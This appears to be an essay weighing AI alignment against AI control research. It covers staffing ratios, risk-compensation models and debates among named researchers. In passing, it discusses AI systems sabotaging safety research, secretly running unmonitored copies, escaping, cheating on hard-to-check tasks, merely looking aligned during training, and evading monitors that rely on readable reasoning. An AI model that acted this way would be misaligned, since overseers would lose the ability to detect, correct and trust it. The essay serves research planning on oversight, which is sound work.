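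Control can also make alignment research easier. Xu points out that safe use of AI systems depends on how aligned they are compared with how aligned they need to be, and control lowers the level needed. One plan in the replies is to use controlled AIs for research until they can help build systems trustworthy enough to take over the work. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubts that this would solve alignment, because parts of the problem are philosophically confusing and it would be hard to trust an unaligned system's work on them. The reply is that plenty of useful alignment work is easier to check, and that control could give researchers more time even if the AIs contributed nothing.

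A controlled system could still cause a catastrophe during that time. If the chance is 1% each month, it is about 11% over one year and 21% over two. The second year is worth it only if the research done that year lowers the later risk by more than the added 10 percentage points.

Research on goals can in turn improve control. Anthropic wants researchers to deliberately build misaligned models and see whether any can get past all its checks. The checks need work if one succeeds, but finding none that can is only mildly reassuring, because models can be misaligned in many other ways. Interpretability is useful for both levers.

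Rules can get companies to use what researchers have already invented. A safeguard that no company uses doesn't change the third factor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that governments require leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, and expects insurers to demand minimum safety measures in return. Voluntary standards are a gentler option. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI plans to help developers agree on practices that could later inform formal standards, but doesn't seek to impose them.

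### Can safeguards make things worse?

People sometimes respond to safer technology by taking more risks. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* shows how far this could go in a model of one AI lab, which chooses its capabilities *C* to maximise

e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

The lab's choice, *C*, depends on the chance of survival, which rises with safety work, *S*, and on the lab's benefit if everyone survives. That benefit depends on *k*, which is how much better life without the AI is than a catastrophe. The lab's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*.

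Take *k* = 1 and *S* = 2. The lab chooses *C* = 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. If outside researchers double *S* to 4 and the lab changes nothing, the chance rises to 78%. But the lab's best choice is now to triple its capabilities to *C* = 3, which lowers the chance to 47%. A rule capping *C* at 1 would have kept it at 78%, so safety research and limits on capability can be worth much more together than apart.

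This result assumes that a lab is holding back a lot because of safety and that its possible gains from stopping are unlimited. A commenter doubted that labs were holding back much. If they are already going as fast as they can, they have no restraint to give up, and safety work makes them safer. Trammell mostly agreed about the present but thought this might change. Trammell also expects that risk compensation usually cancels only part of the benefit of safety work.

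Competition can cancel the benefit of safety gains. *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* (Modeling Cooperation, 2022) describes a model in which companies use a safety breakthrough to build riskier systems and beat their rivals, until the benefit is gone. In this model, small safety gains may do nothing until companies reach the point where more performance is too expensive. Modeling Cooperation considers an actual increase in risk possible but highly unlikely in practice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that share the risk of a disaster. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they found that the firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Safeguards that made racing less dangerous could therefore remove a reason to stop.

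Wei Dai similarly objects that control makes AI more useful commercially, which speeds up the race and makes a pause harder. One reply is that AI might advance perhaps 5% faster if everyone who might work on control worked on capabilities instead, and control research should speed it up far less than that. This is fairly convincing for research into catching rare, deliberate sabotage, which most customers will never notice, but less so for safeguards that let companies give agents jobs they would otherwise be too nervous to assign.

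Another worry is that control could create false comfort. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit argues that control would mostly stop the medium-sized incidents that might have frightened governments into acting. A company that caught its AI misbehaving would have a strong incentive to announce that its safety systems had worked. Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back ten-year floods but not fifty-year ones. People build houses by the river because it seems safe, so a fifty-year flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

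Critics replied that this means refusing to protect the people who already live by the river. Some of the worst things an AI could do, such as sabotaging safety research or secretly running an unmonitored copy of itself, might never be visible outside the company, so without control there might be no warning. The disagreement is partly about whether outsiders would hear of the incidents that control catches. A rule requiring companies to report those incidents would keep the warning without the damage, which is another case where governance makes control more valuable.

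Some people also fear that treating models as enemies will help make later models hostile. Those models will train on text about how developers monitored and tested earlier ones, and might learn that an AI is the sort of character that tries to escape. Defenders of control reply that a model this suggestible would be unreliable in ordinary use too, so developers would have good reason to fix it. They also think that being honest with models about the purpose of the safeguards would be a much less drastic remedy than removing the safeguards. Nobody seems to know how large the effect is.

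### When a mixture beats a single lever

Multiplying the levers' chances of failure to get the total risk doesn't by itself favour spreading effort. If each researcher cut one lever's chance of failure by 2% of its current value, 20 researchers would leave 67% of the risk however we divided them. Spreading them across levers does better if later recruits to a lever achieve less than earlier ones, as the usual return curves assume.

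Splitting effort across levers also does better when we don't know which levers will work. Suppose there are two teams, and each cuts the chance of failure on its lever by 70% if that lever works and by nothing if it doesn't. Goals and safeguards each have an independent 50% chance of working. If both teams work on goals, 9% of the risk remains when that lever works and all of it remains when it doesn't, for an average of about 55%. If one team works on each lever, each lever leaves 65% of the risk on average, so together they leave 65% of 65%, or about 42%.

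| Assumption | Risk left with both teams on goals | Risk left with one team on each lever |
|---|---|---|
| Even chances, independent | 55% | 42% |
| Even chances, but both levers work or neither does | 55% | 55% |
| Goals 90% likely to work, safeguards 20%, independent | 18% | 32% |

The mixture has no advantage in the middle row, where the levers fail together. So the best lever to add is one unlikely to fail for the same reason as the first. This is a reason to combine alignment with control or capability limits instead of adding another similar training method. In the last row, one lever is so much more promising that both teams should work on it. They should also work on the same lever if it achieves nothing with only one team.

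The field can cover several levers without each donor or researcher doing so. For example, if everyone else is working on goals, a donor who wants one team on each lever should give everything to safeguards.

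## Should researchers move from alignment to AI control, or the other way?

People who have compared the two fields recommend between one and eight alignment researchers for each control researcher. The present ratio is about 4.5 to 1, so some want a larger share of researchers working on control and others want a larger share working on alignment. They broadly agree on comparing what one more researcher would achieve in each field, but disagree mainly about how much of the danger control could ever remove.

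### Xu's case for an even split

Mark Xu's *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* (autumn 2024) argues that people should move between the two fields until the same amount of extra work in either would reduce the risk of catastrophe equally. Xu guessed that this balance would be close to 50/50 among the post's readers. On that guess, a reader working on alignment had roughly a 45% chance of doing more good in control.

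Those two numbers imply that Xu thought alignment had about ten researchers for each one in control. If moving 45% of alignment researchers to control would split the total evenly, alignment must start with about 91% of it. By the July 2026 estimate, alignment has 180 of the 220 people in the two fields, or 82%. An even split would now require 70 of those 180 to move, which is 39%.

Xu's main reason for favoring control is that it is easier to make progress on. Control researchers can borrow from security specialists, who have long worked on stopping insiders from stealing data or leaking national secrets. They can also assume the worst about a model's goals and ask what it could get away with, without first settling what deception is or how likely it is. Many alignment proposals, by contrast, depend on disputed assumptions about how models think and learn.

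For the same reasons, Xu expects control research to be easier to automate, and easier to do in a hurry just before very capable AI arrives. But this partly undermines the case for switching to control now. If AIs can soon do the work easily, someone who does it today mostly just gets it done sooner.

Xu also expects established security professionals to find a good control proposal convincing, which would help get it adopted. This advantage may be smaller than it sounds. In the discussion of Xu's argument, a member of the Redwood team regretted focusing on the methods that best support a clear, cautious safety argument, because companies probably won't make such arguments.

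Xu blames much of the neglect of control on the mistaken belief that one aligned AI would make the world safe with a single decisive act. People who believed this had little use for early systems that were only safe enough to help with research. If Xu is right, much of the neglect had little to do with control's merit, and neglect of that kind is the most promising.

### Does control address most of the risk?

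In January 2025 John Wentworth argued the opposite in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. In his view, control addresses only a small part of the risk, so it could be a poor choice even if it is neglected and easy to work on. Control researchers mainly want to stop deliberate sabotage by the first AI systems that can transform research. Those systems will probably be about as capable as people, and Wentworth expects most catastrophes to come from the much more capable systems built afterwards.

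In Wentworth's typical story, a company asks its early AI to work out how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", which looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely test the answer, because that would mean building a superintelligence. The company's alignment team has only worked on weaker systems, so it misses the mistake. The company goes ahead, and people lose control. Guarding against the early AI would not have helped, because it was not plotting anything or trying to break a rule.

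Some invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. Suppose early systems have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe through sabotage. (Wentworth thinks estimates of 2% to 20% are sensible.) If they don't, superintelligence has a 60% chance of causing one later. The total risk is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 64%

Halving the early risk lowers the total risk only to 62%, because most of the worlds that control saves are lost later anyway. Cutting the later risk by a tenth, from 60% to 54%, lowers it further, to 59%.

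The ranking reverses if superintelligence is much safer than that. If the later risk is 10%, the total risk is 19%. Halving the early risk removes 4.5 percentage points, while cutting the later risk by a tenth removes 0.9.

Well-informed people disagree about the later risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, has lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Paul Christiano is much less reassured, and thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of making a superintelligence do what we ask (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

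Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied to Wentworth that preventing early AIs from escaping or badly sabotaging research would reduce the risk in a wide range of cases. The point about research matters most because it connects the early risk to the later one. An AI that quietly spoils alignment research might do no visible damage itself but still cause a catastrophe later. In the first example, if halving the early risk also lowered the later risk from 60% to 55%, the total would fall to 57%, and control would reduce the total risk more than direct work on superintelligence.

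This reply doesn't cover an AI that tries honestly but gets the answer wrong. Shlegeris's definition of control includes getting useful research out of AIs that are plotting against us, but not out of AIs that aren't. So if Wentworth is right that honest mistakes are the main danger, the reply is weak.

Wentworth also assumes that companies will leave much of the hard thinking to AI. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind denies that this is his company's plan, and compares using AI researchers to hiring more staff. But he accepts that a new hire's work may look good only because the manager can't judge it, so the same danger remains on a smaller scale.

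Shlegeris wasn't convinced that control should get less than about 20% of all safety research. On the July 2026 figures, that share would be 150 of 750 people, compared with the 40 who work on control now. Wentworth answered Shlegeris about eight months later, saying they had found the point they disagreed on but had not argued about it. Wentworth expects plotting by early AIs to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

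Wentworth and Xu had already disagreed about importance in general. Wentworth thinks it is usually better for a thousand people to work on a major bottleneck, each with a low chance of success, than to make steady progress on something neglected that isn't a bottleneck. Xu replied that effort should go where it reduces total risk fastest, rather than to the largest part of the risk.

Xu's rule works less well if solving the smaller problem achieves nothing until someone solves the bigger one. Xu replies that we don't know where the bottlenecks are, and that so little work has gone into control that doing more would help us find out. Wentworth thinks we already know enough about where they are.

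### How Harris gets to eight to one

Alec Harris, the LessWrong contributor who produced the July 2026 headcounts, wants eight people working on alignment for every one working on control. Harris is worried about power-seeking, and in *Power-seeking agents will likely be developed* expects that training on long tasks will make models care more about consequences and therefore seek power.

The calculation starts from the hope that AIs will do much of the alignment research. Control helps if it lets people use AIs that could otherwise take over. Harris calls the range of capability where this is possible the control window. On an invented scale, the weakest AI that could take over without any control research scores 200. The cheapest and most effective safeguards might make the window run from 200 to 225. Another control researcher would then have to extend it past 225, where AIs are better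 at defeating safeguards.

Alignment also has a window, a range of capabilities in which otherwise dangerous AIs are aligned enough not to take over. Harris expects extra work to extend this window further than the control window, because the difficulties in alignment come from training methods and data rather than from a clever opponent. Extending the window to more capable AIs is worth more because those AIs can do better research.

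People often reject alignment methods that won't work on superintelligence, but accept control methods that only have to work on early AIs. Comparing the two windows corrects this double standard. One commenter admitted to it, and said Harris's argument had made them reconsider their view that most people should focus on control. The same commenter doubted the claim that alignment has no opponent, because training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, including merely looking aligned.

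Harris estimates from this that control would be about a quarter as valuable as alignment if equal numbers of people worked on each. That figure doesn't follow from the windows, and someone who accepted every step of the argument could still say a half or a tenth.

Control then gets a bonus for being neglected. Alignment has about four times as many people, which would make the bonus fourfold on a logarithmic curve, but Harris guesses that control runs out of ideas twice as fast and so halves it. With a fourfold penalty and a twofold bonus, the next alignment researcher does twice as much good as the next control researcher. At 8:1 the bonus would be fourfold and would cancel the penalty. In short,

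target ratio = penalty at equal staffing × relative speed at which control runs out of ideas = 4 × 2 = 8

The table halves each input in turn.

| Input halved | Value of the next alignment researcher, relative to control | Target ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8:1 |
| Penalty at equal staffing, from 4 to 2 | 1 | 4:1 |
| Speed at which ideas run out, from 2 to 1 | 1 | 4:1 |
| Present staffing ratio, from 4:1 to 2:1 | 4 | 8:1 |

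Harris's advice therefore depends on two guesses. If either is double the true value, the present split is already about right. The staffing estimate, the only input based on a count, is used only to measure how far the present split is from the target.

The calculation may also count crowding twice. Harris defines the fourfold penalty by asking which field would be better to work in if both had the same number of people. The answer depends on how many good ideas each field would have left at that size, so the penalty should already reflect how quickly control runs out of them. If it does, the balance on a logarithmic curve is 4:1. The 8:1 figure is right only if the penalty excludes the supply of ideas.

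If returns fall faster in control than in alignment, the best ratio of alignment to control researchers could be even lower, because the value of adding a control researcher rises faster as people leave the field. Suppose that with 110 people in each field, the next alignment researcher is worth four times as much as the next control researcher, and that returns follow *k* = 1 in alignment and *k* = 2 in control. The best division of the 220 people is then about 155 in alignment and 65 in control, or 2.4:1.

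Even if 8:1 is the right ratio of alignment to control researchers, no one has to leave control. Harris would prefer to bring people into alignment from other safety work, such as interpretability. If control kept 40 people, alignment would need 320, which is 140 more than it has now. Harris also doesn't think being off by a factor of two is a terrible mistake.

### Why commenters wanted a lower ratio

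One commenter would have said three or four to one. They agreed that alignment work has become more tractable, because researchers can now experiment on models closer to the ones that matter. But AI companies are already keen to do much of it. They also expected control to stay useful for longer, since people can stop an AI from thinking in secret and can examine anything suspicious it does.

Another commenter leaned towards two or three to one, arguing that control helps long before an AI could take over. Suppose an imperfectly aligned model cheats on 10% of the tasks that people find hard to check, which include many alignment experiments. If control measures cut that to 2%, alignment researchers could rely much more on the results of those experiments. A third commenter pointed out that an AI too weak to take over might still have bad long-term goals and sabotage the research meant to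 align its successors.

Both comments extend Harris's window downwards. If control begins to matter at 175 instead of 200, the window up to 225 is 50 points wide rather than 25. That would double the value of another control researcher whose work helped across the whole range. The wider window would add no value if safeguards that take little work already dealt with the weaker AIs and the extra research only raised the top of the window.

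The remaining argument for control is that researchers can tell whether they are making progress. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account of a two-day conference that drew 200 people in April, attributes this to control's focus on what a model can do, which is easier to test than its goals. Harris replied that the tests can mislead too, because a team playing a hostile AI may not think of everything a real one would, and future models may work in very different settings.

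The answer to Harris was that researchers could rerun the same experiments at the critical time, on the real models in their real settings. This is a strong point for control, but it suggests that work now should mostly be preparation. Nearly all the speakers at the conference thought that most of the risk lies in the future, and Redwood's Aryan Bhatt warned that many current techniques could become obsolete if models stop reasoning in text that people can read. Improvements measured in today's safeguards may therefore be worth less than they appear.

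### Staffing, returns and importance

Disagreement about current staffing explains very little of the spread in target ratios of alignment to control researchers, which run from 1:1 to 8:1. Estimates of the present ratio are 4.5:1 at established organisations and 3:1 with students and independent researchers included. The choice of estimate changes the direction of the advice only for people whose target lies between the two, such as the commenter who suggested three or four to one. For that target, control should grow faster than alignment by the narrower count but is already big enough by the wider one.

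Disagreement about returns matters more, and nobody has measured the returns in either field. Xu sees plenty of easy work left in control, whereas Harris thinks ideas will run out sooner there than in alignment. *ControlConf 2026* also mentions the hypothesis that companies already have more safety techniques than they are willing to use, because the techniques make their AI less capable. If so, inventing another safeguard would add little, and control researchers could do much more by making existing safeguards reduce capability less.

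The proposed splits differ mostly because of different views about how important each field is. If returns are logarithmic, Xu's even split is right only if the two fields are equally valuable at equal staffing, while an 8:1 split requires alignment to be eight times as valuable. Wentworth would presumably favor an even higher ratio.

The table measures the harm from a wrong answer as the number of researchers the fields would have to lose, starting from the best split, to do equally badly. The calculation assumes logarithmic returns and 220 people.

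| Alignment and control staff | Cost if 1:1 is right | Cost if 8:1 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 110 and 110 | 0 | 64 |
| 165 and 55 | 29 | 13 |
| 180 and 40 (now) | 50 | 4 |
| 196 and 24 | 82 | 0 |

The present split wastes about four people's work if Harris is right, which is a small loss, and about 50 people's work if Xu is right. Even if control were useless, the split would waste only the work of the 40 people working on control. Someone who thinks 1:1 and 8:1 are equally likely to be right, and that the stakes are the same either way, should aim for the average of the two shares, which is 69% in alignment, or about 2.3:1. That would mean moving people towards control.

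Disagreements about importance are hard to settle, but discussion can narrow them. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) describes a similar dispute, in which the two exchanged private statements and revised them until neither wanted to change anything more. They convinced each other on many points and ended up much closer together. Wentworth and Shlegeris stopped once they had identified what they disagreed about.

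### What should one researcher do?

Xu was still working mostly on alignment while recommending that others consider control. This is consistent, because an even split still leaves half the researchers in alignment. Those who stay should be the ones who would lose most by moving, and they aren't always the ones who would be worst at control.

Suppose a unit of control work is worth 1.5 times as much as a unit of alignment work. One alignment researcher could do 20 units a year in alignment or 12 in control, and a colleague could do 6 in alignment or 5 in control. The first should stay in alignment, despite being the better of the two at control, because 12 units of control work are worth 18 units of alignment work, less than the 20 they would give up. The colleague should move to control, because 5 units of control work are worth 7.5 units of alignment work, more than the 6 they would give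 up.

Redwood once suggested that an AI company with two teams of unequal ability should put the better one in charge of control, because over the next eight years the quality of control work would affect the risk more. A commenter on Xu's argument thought this made sense for deciding which safety plan a company should carry out, but not for research, most of which helps with both control and alignment. A very good alignment theorist needn't feel obliged to switch to control because of Redwood's suggestion.

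Some skills suit one field better. Someone who has spent years catching dishonest employees or protecting secrets knows things that control researchers need to know, but would use little of that knowledge in theoretical alignment. Harris thinks control is also less confusing to enter. People agree more about what an AI's attempt to take over would look like than about why an AI would be misaligned, so a beginner is less likely to spend a year on irrelevant work.

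Switching also takes time. If a researcher's work would be *r* times as valuable in the other field, learning the new field takes *t* years, and the work will matter for *T* years, moving is worthwhile when

*r* × (1 − *t*/*T*) > 1

With *r* = 1.5 and nine months of learning, a researcher does more good by moving only if the work will matter for more than two and a quarter years. The gain is about 12% if it will matter for three years, and the loss is 25% if it will matter for only 18 months.

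Expectations about AI progress can therefore decide whether a researcher should switch. Several speakers at ControlConf used a forecast with a one in four chance of superintelligence by mid-2029, which would leave most people time to switch. According to Patel, Christiano sees a one in three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Anyone who agrees with him should be much more reluctant to spend nine months retraining, unless the new work will matter mostly at the very end of the time that remains.

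The same test applies to control researchers considering alignment. On Harris's figures, *r* is 2, so someone equally good at both would gain by moving if the work will matter for more than 18 months. Harris would still rather recruit from interpretability, which makes sense only if interpretability researchers are doing even less good than control researchers.

Newcomers can change the ratio most easily because they have no field to leave. Starting from 180 people in alignment and 40 in control, an even split would take 70 switchers, or 140 recruits who all choose control. If the two fields together grew by 21% a year, McAleese's estimate for technical safety as a whole, recruits alone could close the gap in a little over two and a half years. That is roughly all the time left under the forecast, so anyone who accepts both the forecast and Xu's target needs some people to switch as well.

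Many researchers can contribute to both fields without changing jobs. Xu suggests asking how work such as interpretability, or the study of deliberately misaligned models, could help even if it never produces an aligned AI. A researcher who is unsure about moving could design their next project with that question in mind, and would learn something about *r* before deciding.
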